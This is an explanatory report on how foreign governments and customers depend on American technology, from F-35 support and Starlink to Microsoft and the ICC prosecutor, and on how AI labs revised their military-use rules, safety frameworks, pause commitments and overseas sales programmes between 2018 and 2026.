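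In March 2025, after the Trump administration abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, newspapers in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain asked whether it could also disable their countries' F-35s remotely. Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that this was possible. The Swiss defence ministry said nobody could block the jets electronically and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use them in its own defence. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said, "There is no kill switch", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025).

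The Pentagon has an obvious interest in denying that a switch exists, but TWZ, a military news site, found no evidence of one either. It argued that Washington does not need one. Many of the jet's electronic components come in sealed boxes that only designated facilities may open, so an air force cannot repair them itself. The jet also relies on an American-controlled computer network, which handles maintenance and loads data on enemy air defences before each mission. The jet uses this data to plan the route where radar is least likely to detect it. Most foreign operators depend on facilities in the United States to prepare and test the data.

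If Washington withdrew all this support, an air force could keep some jets flying for a while with stored spares and parts from other jets. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that F-35s without software updates could still fly but would be "much more likely to be shot down". So the buyer would have some time to negotiate or adapt, which it would not have if Washington could turn the aircraft off.

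Israel saw the danger early and negotiated an exception. It can run its F-35s outside the American network, install its own software and do major maintenance at home, though it still needs spare parts from abroad. Britain asked for its own facility to reprogram the jets, but the United States refused in 2009, according to the aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ.

Canada and Portugal said in March 2025 that they were reconsidering their options for fighter jets. Canada had planned to buy nearly 90 F-35s but was under contract for only the first 16. Countries that already depend on the jet have less choice. Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35.

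### Satellite images and Starlink in Ukraine

The same pause in American support cut off some of Ukraine's satellite images. Ukrainian officials had been using a US government portal to get images the government had bought from Maxar, an American satellite company. On 7 March 2025 Maxar confirmed that the US government had temporarily suspended Ukraine's accounts. Access returned within days, after Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal.

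*The US government has most to gain from 'OpenAI for countries'*, a Financial Times opinion piece by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, cites the episode as a case of American technology companies becoming instruments of foreign policy. It fits that description only loosely, because the US government was the customer and stopped sharing what it had bought, so Maxar did not drop a customer of its own. A country that receives a service through another government's contract can lose it without any decision by the company.

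Elon Musk's company SpaceX did make the decision in the case of Starlink, its satellite internet service. Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink soon after the Russian invasion of February 2022. Later that year Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but the drones had no Starlink connection near the coast and the attack failed. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography *Elon Musk* stated that Musk had told his engineers to switch off coverage there. Isaacson later accepted Musk's correction that the coverage had never been on. Musk said he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it because SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war.

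The difference matters for judging Musk's conduct, since refusing a new service is less drastic than cutting one off during an operation. But in both versions a private businessman decided whether a country the United States was arming could carry out an attack. Musk also said American sanctions prevented SpaceX from offering service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to turn it on. If so, Washington could have made the decision but left it to him. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, which made at least part of the arrangement more formal.

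### The prosecutor's email

In November 2024, judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. President Trump responded in February 2025 by sanctioning the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. His order threatened anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support" with fines and prison. In May, the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

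Microsoft's account of this has changed several times. At first it reportedly said that the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton (Digital Watch, *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*). On 28 May Microsoft (2025) said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and that it had never suspended its services to the ICC. The statement did not make clear who had disconnected Khan, since Microsoft could have cut him off while still serving the court. The company declined to explain what it meant by "disconnection" (Techzine, *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*).

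In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to end Khan's service, according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). Microsoft later apologised for an "inaccuracy" in this evidence and asked Parliament to correct it, according to The Register's *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. The court staff's version is now more credible because Microsoft has withdrawn its clearest denial.

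Neither Microsoft nor the court had much choice. An American who breaks the sanctions risks up to twenty years in prison or a fine of $1 million, and the wording is vague. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* quotes a campaigner for the court who says her colleagues ask every day what "material support" means. Vague rules with heavy penalties encourage companies to cut off more than the law requires, and the Dutch government, which hosts the court, has talked to its suppliers to prevent this.

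The court announced in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, software from a German state-owned company. The switch will not end its dependence on American technology, because its prosecutors also store and analyse evidence on systems from companies in Chicago and Boston. Relying on European suppliers may not be safe either. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* reported in September 2026 that ProcoliX, a Dutch cloud and email provider, had also dropped the court as companies feared American sanctions.

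On 9 October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions to the entire court and gave American businesses six months to end their ties with it, according to *‘Piece by piece’* (Quell, 2026). The Treasury issued several exemptions the same day, including one for certain telecommunications and business software (Mr. Sanctions, *October 9, 2026*, 2026). The court may therefore keep some American services, but only with Washington's permission.

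Microsoft had tried to reassure European customers before the email story broke. In April 2025 it promised to contest "vigorously" any government order to halt its European cloud services (Chan, 2025, *Microsoft says it will ‘vigorously’ contest any government orders*). It also said it would make this promise binding in its contracts with European governments. The promise has some value, but Microsoft might lose in court, and an order to shut down cloud services in Europe is different from sanctions that make it a crime to serve a particular person.

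Microsoft can also cut off a customer under its own rules, without an order from Washington. In September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. An article in The Guardian had led Microsoft to review how the Israeli military used its technology. In the same year, by the court staff's account, Microsoft also cut off the prosecutor whom Washington had punished for pursuing Israel's leaders.

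### What the CLOUD Act allows

The American government can use sanctions to stop a company from serving a foreign customer, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets its investigators obtain the customer's data. Under the Act, a provider under American jurisdiction must produce data that it controls in response to a valid warrant or other legal demand, even if the data is in another country. The Act settled a dispute that began in 2013, when Microsoft refused to hand over emails it stored in Ireland and argued that an American warrant did not apply there. Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court could rule. The Act also allows agreements under which foreign police can request data directly from American companies, and Britain and Australia have signed such agreements.

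Schaake argues in the Financial Times that the Act undermines OpenAI's offer of "data sovereignty" to countries that buy its systems, and that these systems will contain a "critical backdoor" for the US government. She is right that a data centre on a country's own soil does not protect its data if an American company controls that data. But "backdoor" is too strong, because the Act does not give officials a standing connection to anyone's servers or oblige companies to build one. Investigators need a legal demand, normally a judge's warrant for the content of messages, and a provider can ask a court to reject some demands that conflict with foreign law. The Act also gives the government no power to switch a service off.

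Customers can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the key, as Milward suggested to the MPs. The company could then hand over only unreadable data. This works less well for an AI model, which normally has to process a request unencrypted to answer it.

### Where the comparison with AI labs holds

Lockheed Martin's foreign customers know that the US government decides who may buy its fighters, and they sign agreements that set out how they may use them. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme despite such agreements, and its standard terms for foreign military sales let it cancel undelivered weapons when the national interest requires. But a buyer that knows the terms can plan around them or, like Israel, negotiate better ones. An AI lab's customers have usually agreed terms only with the company, although the lab's home government may have the final say over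 their access.

The labs have also encouraged a different expectation by presenting their missions as universal. OpenAI now sells to governments under the slogan of AI on "democratic rails", while saying it will work closely with the US government. Schaake points out that its first customer under this programme was the United Arab Emirates, which the campaign group Freedom House classifies as "Not Free". A foreign government might reasonably wonder whether its continued access would depend on the lab's principles or on American policy.

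Arms sales leave a better public record, at least when they are large enough that the government must notify Congress. The Arms Export Control Act requires notice when the government approves a sale, an upgrade or a resale, but not when it stops supporting weapons it has already delivered. Congress would have 30 days to formally review the sale of missiles to Indonesia, while the Act would give it no similar period to consider a decision to withhold their spare parts.

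The biggest difference is how quickly a cut-off takes effect. An air force that loses American support still has its aircraft, but a customer who loses access to a hosted AI model can no longer use it at all. Anthropic switched off two models within hours of the June 2026 order. This makes an AI lab more like Microsoft or the portal that supplied Ukraine's satellite images than like an arms maker. Khan could move to another email provider, but a customer who loses the best available model may find no equal substitute. An open-weight model on a country's own computers is safe from such a cut-off and, unlike an F-35, does not wear out. However, newer models will overtake it, and the chips it runs on will eventually need replacing.

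## What the labs promised the world and how the wording changed, 2018–2026

The AI labs addressed their early promises to humanity in general and named no country in them. Between 2024 and 2026 they rewrote many of these promises or made exceptions to them, and several of the new versions distinguish between countries.

### Promises that named no country

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit research organisation. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI "for the benefit of all" and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also said its main fiduciary duty, the kind a trustee owes a beneficiary, was to humanity.

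OpenAI promised in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, so the Charter does not settle who would judge the other project's values or whether a Chinese project could qualify.

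Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company said it would not pursue certain applications, including weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. The Principles did not rule out military customers, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

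Governments made a similar promise in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI should be safe and that frontier developers had a particularly strong responsibility for making it so. The leading Western labs and a smaller group of governments supported a separate statement on testing models before release, but China did not join it.

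The companies made their fullest joint promise at the next summit, in Seoul, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Electronic Specifier's *Tech companies agree safety commitments on development of AI* lists nine American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and one Chinese lab, Zhipu.ai. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

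Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the signatories promised to assess their models' risks throughout development and use, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be unacceptable, and explain how they would stay below them. Each signatory that had not yet published a safety framework would do so. The UK government announced that the signatories would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks.

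The Chinese company Zhipu signed, but the law firm Freshfields notes that China was not among the 27 countries that, along with the European Union, agreed to a ministerial statement on shared risk thresholds at the same summit.

Each company set its own thresholds, and the text asked companies to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. Companies could also keep sensitive details from the public while sharing them with those governments. So even this promise to the whole world gave a lab's home government a better view of its safety work than other countries would get.

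### How the military clauses changed

Over thirteen months, four American companies loosened their published limits on military and intelligence work. OpenAI and Google rewrote their rules, while Anthropic and Meta kept most of the wording and made exceptions for selected governments.

| Company and date | Earlier wording | Later wording | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" uses | No using the service to "develop or use weapons" or injure others; no mention of the military | Rewritten |
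| Anthropic, June 2024 | No designing or using weapons; no "battlefield management applications" | Similar bans, but Anthropic may "tailor use restrictions" in contracts with certain governments | Excepted |
| Meta, November 2024 | No military, warfare or espionage uses of its Llama models | Same text, but American agencies and their contractors may use Llama for national security | Excepted |
| Google, February 2025 | A list of refused applications, including weapons and some surveillance | No such list; a promise of "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law and human rights | Rewritten |

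The news site The Intercept drew attention to OpenAI's change. OpenAI said it had wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. It also said that some national security uses fitted its mission, such as its work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure software. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, told The Intercept that the old policy had clearly ruled out military work, while the new one stressed flexibility and compliance with the law. The DARPA project explains the change better than the wish for simplicity does, since OpenAI could have shortened its policy and still kept the word "military".

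In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American arms company, to improve systems that detect and shoot down drones. OpenAI said the work was defensive and consistent with its policies. But those policies included a new ban on weapons and also forbade customers to destroy property, and a system that destroys drones is hard to distinguish from a weapon in the ordinary sense of the word. OpenAI may well have reinterpreted its policies, though the public record does not prove it.

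### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred businesses from using its model, Claude, to gather information on a group in order to track it or report on its members' identities, and had no clause about government contracts. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) still barred tracking people's communications without their consent, but a new clause let Anthropic agree to different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if it judged the safeguards adequate. An American intelligence agency that wanted to use Claude to sort the intercepted messages of a trafficking ring abroad, for example, could now ask for a contract that allowed the work.

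Anthropic described exceptions of this kind in its announcement. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for purposes such as combating human trafficking, exposing covert influence campaigns and warning of military activity. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons. It also limited the exceptions to models in the lower of the two risk classes it had defined in detail by then, but the clause in the public policy has no such limit.

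The clause doesn't reserve these contracts for the United States. But the same announcement offered Claude through an online marketplace for American intelligence agencies, and Anthropic decides which governments qualify. A Brazilian agency with the same trafficking case could apply, but Anthropic has published no criteria for qualifying. The people whose messages were at stake couldn't read the contract either. Anthropic did tell the public that exceptions existed and roughly what they covered, which is more than the telegraph companies told their customers about SHAMROCK.

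Anthropic has since made its general rules on weapons and surveillance much longer. The version of the *Usage Policy* (2026) in force since 12 November bans software for targeting and fire control, the arming of drones, and tools that improve a surveillance system. The clause on government contracts has not changed. It does not say which restrictions a contract may relax, so Anthropic could choose to exempt a government from any of the new bans.

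The rules for police have changed in a less obvious way. In 2024 Anthropic banned all official law-enforcement uses except for a few, such as summarising documents and locating missing persons. It replaced this list in 2025, saying the update made its position clearer and did "not change what is allowed or prohibited". The current policy bans police uses that violate liberty or human rights, along with specific activities such as predictive policing and recommending whom to arrest. A police use covered by neither the 2024 exceptions nor the current bans was therefore forbidden in 2024 and is apparently permitted now. This makes it doubtful that the written rules stayed the same, though Anthropic may have been allowing such uses all along.

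### Meta and Google name their side

Meta's case was unusual because anyone could download its Llama models, and Meta had no practical way to stop a foreign army from using them. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an older Llama model. Meta said this use broke its rules. On 4 November it announced that American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama, and it soon extended the offer to close American allies.

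Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, presented the exception as a way to support American security and to make American open models, rather than Chinese ones, the world standard. The report about the Chinese researchers may have affected the timing of Meta's announcement, but agreements with so many contractors probably took longer than three days to arrange. The exception helped those contractors more than the ban had hindered anyone else, since companies like Lockheed Martin would have obeyed the ban and the Chinese researchers had evidently ignored it.

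Google gave its reasons in a post by James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory. They described a global competition for AI leadership amid increasingly complex geopolitics, and argued that "democracies should lead in AI development". They also wrote that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". Human Rights Watch criticised Google for abandoning its own red lines.

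The critics could point out that the new Principles are less precise. An outsider who learned that Google was building a weapon could have said that it had broken the 2018 Principles. Google could now reply that it had provided appropriate oversight, and Google decides what counts as appropriate.

### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, allowed the company to release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. It made no exception based on what other developers did. The April 2025 version added that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

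OpenAI wrote this exception into the framework itself, on the condition that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous capability protects fewer people if it is already available elsewhere. The weakness is that the other developer could be in any country, including one where the US government has no authority, so a careless release in Shanghai could lead OpenAI to lower the safeguards on a product used in São Paulo.

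Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments. OpenAI had ended a requirement to test certain customised versions of its models, and he said it had left this change off its list of revisions.

Google made a similar point about rivals in its February 2025 safety framework. It described its mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry and said they would protect society only if other developers matched them.

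OpenAI also moved away from its promise to help a safer rival. Euronews (2026) reported in April 2026 that the company's new principles omitted it. In a blog post that month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, likened AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things" and argued for sharing the technology broadly so that no one would hold the ring. The old promise responded to the worry that a race would leave no time for safety. Broad sharing is a new answer to that worry, but it does not slow a race down. OpenAI still had the 2018 Charter, which contains the promise, on its website in June, so for a time it published both sets of principles.

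OpenAI also changed the mission statement in its legal filings, according to a comparison by Fortune (2026). In 2016, the company wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The later statement keeps the goal of benefiting all humanity but no longer mentions safety or freedom from financial pressure.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

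Anthropic released its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy's core promise, quoted in PC Gamer, was that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the promise covered both developing and deploying models, and that later versions kept it until 2026.

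Anthropic revised the policy several times before then. According to Anthropic's (2026) revision log, the company admitted in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

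A revision in May 2025 mattered more for foreign espionage. Anthropic was about to apply its next level of security, designed to prevent the theft of a model's trained parameters. The earlier text did not require this level to stop the most sophisticated employees working for foreign states. The revision extended that exclusion to all employees compromised by a state and to sophisticated insiders acting for other reasons. Anthropic called the revision minor and activated the new safeguards under the narrower requirement the same month.

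On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its entire Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. In the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own.

The recommendation and Anthropic's own plan differ greatly for a model that could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new biological weapon. The recommendation is that a developer be able to make a strong case that even well-resourced groups could not get dangerous help from the model or steal it. This would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones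 to more kinds of use, and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting such threats. An appendix adds commitments that apply only if Anthropic is confident that competitors are doing the same.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests had become ambiguous. Models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company could hardly meet the highest security requirements without help, since RAND considered its top security level "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

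The later policy adds a collective-action argument that if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the others would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises were worth anything. He asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

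Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it published the new text and its reasons, so the change was formally a revision, not a breach. But the promise to pause was valuable only because it would bind the company when pausing went against its interests. By its own account, Anthropic removed the promise before reaching the levels at which it expected the requirements to become very hard to meet.

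The rewrite also affects Anthropic's promises at Seoul. The Seoul commitments make no exception for what competitors do, and Anthropic's split between plans and recommendations and OpenAI's clause on rivals fit awkwardly with them. Both companies can still claim to comply, because each sets its own thresholds and can change them. The practical meaning of the commitments has shifted with no edit to their wording, which is closer to reinterpretation than the labs' revisions of their own documents.

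Some later revisions tightened or clarified the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic stated explicitly that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought a pause was appropriate. It also authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

### A rule based on Chinese ownership

Some changes tightened the rules. Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies could still sign up through subsidiaries abroad. On 4 September 2025 it extended the ban to any organisation majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported countries, wherever it operates. A software firm in Singapore with a 60 per cent Chinese owner, for example, would lose access.

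Anthropic's 2025 restriction on sales to Chinese firms was new in applying a test of ownership. Anthropic's terms had already excluded China, and OpenAI had blocked Chinese developers in 2024. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) therefore overstated the change when it called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. A commentator quoted by the Daily Tribune (2025) more accurately called it the first "formal, public prohibition of this kind" from a major American AI company.

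Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argued that Chinese law could compel Chinese-controlled firms, wherever they were based, to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Britain had raised a similar concern about Huawei as a supplier, whereas Anthropic was concerned about its customers. Anthropic also said that these firms could use its models to improve their own and compete with American and allied companies.

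Anthropic did not cite any government order, and an executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already publicly advocated technological sanctions on China. In Norris's terms, the company's goals already matched the state's, so Washington had no need to ask. The rule affects a customer in Singapore as an export control would, except that the customer has no licensing office to apply to.

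### The delay and the release pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the security of the model's parameters and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

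Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The company wanted to improve its filters against misuse first.

Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its promise to pause. No rule required this. The company was using the freedom it had spelled out in April, so nobody outside it could have demanded the pause or can insist that it last. The pause was also only partial. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general halt as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

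How much the delay will achieve is uncertain, but its cost to Anthropic is easier to see, since a release pause withholds products that customers would pay for. The announcement also had a political purpose. Amodei presented these steps as demonstrating the principles he wanted Congress to put into law. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to his call in September for a slowdown. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

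### State demand, competition and evidence about risk

Government demand is most visible in the military clauses. Anthropic announced its exceptions under the heading "Adapting to government needs", OpenAI pointed to a project with a Pentagon agency, and Meta named the American contractors that would use Llama. In these examples, governments acted as customers. None of the four companies said a government had ordered the change or cited test results showing that military uses had become safer.

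The changes to the labs' safety frameworks had more to do with competition. OpenAI's clause applies only when a rival has released something, and Anthropic argued mainly that it could not accept the disadvantages of being cautious alone. The American government influenced these changes largely by not acting. Anthropic had hoped governments would eventually impose strict safeguards on everyone, and it gave up part of its own promise when they did not.

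New evidence about risk best explains some of the rules the labs tightened. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets and government propaganda offices had used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites, and it gathers the company's scattered bans on such campaigns into one section. Evidence is a weaker explanation for the end of the promise to pause. If tests can no longer show that a model is safe, labs have good reason to redesign the tests but little reason to weaken their obligation to stop. The justification for that step has to come from the political climate and the difficulty of acting alone.

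The causes of the change in wording are hardest to separate when it concerns China. Google's statement that democracies should lead in AI reflected American policy, the company's commercial interest and a view about whose AI would be most dangerous. Anthropic's statement on Chinese ownership likewise cited both military risks and the danger of commercial competition. Whichever of these reasons a company sincerely believed, it would write much the same announcement.

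There is some evidence that demand from the state alone was not enough to make a lab loosen its rules. American law-enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's limits on surveillance in 2025, and the limits annoyed the Trump administration, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*. Anthropic kept the limits, and its 2026 policy describes the forbidden surveillance in more detail.

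The timing of the February 2026 rewrite still leaves room for suspicion, because Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms for what the military could do with Claude. But the scaling policy covers a different subject, how Anthropic tests and protects its models, and no public document connects it to the dispute. The reasons Anthropic gave for the rewrite had also been building up for a long time. Dated internal drafts would show whether Anthropic had decided to drop the promise before the Pentagon began to pressure the company.

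## Selling American AI abroad with government backing, 2025–2026

While the labs were rewriting their promises, OpenAI was asking the US government to help American AI companies win customers abroad. It sent its proposals to the White House in March 2025, four months before President Trump ordered a federal programme to do this.

### OpenAI's plan for "democratic AI"

While preparing its AI Action Plan, the White House asked for suggestions. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, responded for the company, arguing that export policy should both keep technology from China and get as much of the world as possible to build on American systems. He called these systems "democratic AI" and said their principles included free competition and freedom for users. Another principle was that governments should not use AI to control their citizens or to "threaten or coerce other states".

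Lehane wanted to adapt the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that sorted countries into three tiers and limited how much computing power many of them could buy. OpenAI proposed putting more countries in the top tier. A country could qualify by committing to use AI in ways that gave its citizens more freedom, provided there was little risk of American chips leaking to China. The middle tier would hold only countries that had failed to stop such leaks, and they could work their way up. China and a few countries aligned with it would get nothing.

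In May 2025, the administration announced that it would rescind the tiered rule, which it had never enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026. The administration did adopt the idea of actively promoting American AI, but the policy did not necessarily come from OpenAI, since other American technology companies also stood to gain from it.

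Lehane also warned against building on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, because Beijing could compel the company to manipulate them. He compared the risk to the one posed by Huawei. A customer in Brazil could similarly worry that Washington might compel OpenAI to manipulate its models.

### What partner countries receive and invest

On 7 May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, an offer to governments that wanted their own AI infrastructure (OpenAI, 2025). Lehane said the idea came from the Paris AI summit that February, where several countries had asked for a version of Stargate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*. Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX, planned to spend up to $500 billion on American AI infrastructure by 2029.

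A partner country gets help building data centres on its soil, a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and culture, and a fund for local start-ups financed jointly with OpenAI. In return, the country helps pay for the data centres and invests in expanding Stargate. OpenAI wanted ten such projects in the first phase and said it would pursue them "in coordination with the US government".

The launch announcement again described democratic AI, but its examples no longer included the principle against coercing other states. OpenAI may just have shortened the list, but that principle would have mattered most to a foreign government about to depend on an American supplier.

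Ten days later OpenAI published a short paper on security. The paper's three guiding principles are to extend American technological leadership, to build an international coalition for American-made democratic AI, and to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in the United States. OpenAI also repeats its mission to benefit all of humanity and says that, although the mission is global, working closely with the US government "best advances democratic AI". It doesn't explain what would happen if the government's interests diverged from those of the rest of humanity.

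In the paper, OpenAI promises to evaluate the risks of each new model before deploying it, and warns that some advanced models may be too risky for certain places under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could therefore decline to run its newest model in a data centre that a partner has paid for. The partner would have trouble telling whether the reason was safety or American policy, because OpenAI consults US export-control officials about these partnerships and the paper doesn't specify which places would be unsuitable.

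### Stargate UAE

The United Arab Emirates became the first partner on 22 May 2025. *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), an official Emirati account, lists the companies as G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco. They agreed to build a cluster of AI computers in Abu Dhabi, on a new campus planned for five gigawatts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the cluster will use one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the first 200 megawatts should go live in 2026. The UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites.

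G42, an Emirati technology company, pays for the buildings, while OpenAI and Oracle operate the data centre, as IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* explains. OpenAI calls the result "sovereign AI capability". In a stricter sense, a country has sovereign AI if it can keep the system running without a foreign government's permission. The UAE would own the buildings but rely on American companies to run the machines and supply the models. Washington could cut off access to those models. Lawfare recounts that it cut foreign users off from Anthropic's newest models for 18 days in June 2026.

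Britain also became a partner. In *Introducing Stargate UK*, OpenAI promises that its models can run on computers in Britain for specialised uses "where jurisdiction matters". This would help a British hospital that must keep patient records in the country, but the hospital would still depend on OpenAI for the model.

### For and against the Gulf deals

The Gulf states have money and are eager to buy. *America's AI Exports Program*, a set of recommendations from the American think tank IFP, notes that they also have favourable regulations, which made ambitious agreements possible in May 2025. If American companies refused to build there, these governments could buy Chinese technology instead. A deal also gives Washington a chance to set security conditions.

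The objections concern who would control the computing power. IFP warns that large amounts of it could enable new military capabilities, and that chips could reach China. Schaake pointed out that the authoritarian UAE is an odd first customer for democratic AI. Under OpenAI's March proposal, a government could qualify by promising to use AI in ways that expanded freedom, but OpenAI did not explain how anyone would check that an authoritarian government kept its promise.

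Anthropic was more reluctant to deal with the Gulf, but it changed its position on investment. In 2024 it ruled out taking Saudi money. In July 2025 WIRED published a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, although he expected this to enrich dictators. He still opposed large training clusters in the region because he thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments control over the AI supply chain. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's funding round that September.

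Amodei's distinction is reasonable but incomplete. A government might try to seize a model held in a data centre on its territory, which a minority investor can't do. But an investor can still gain influence over a company that expects to need more of its money.

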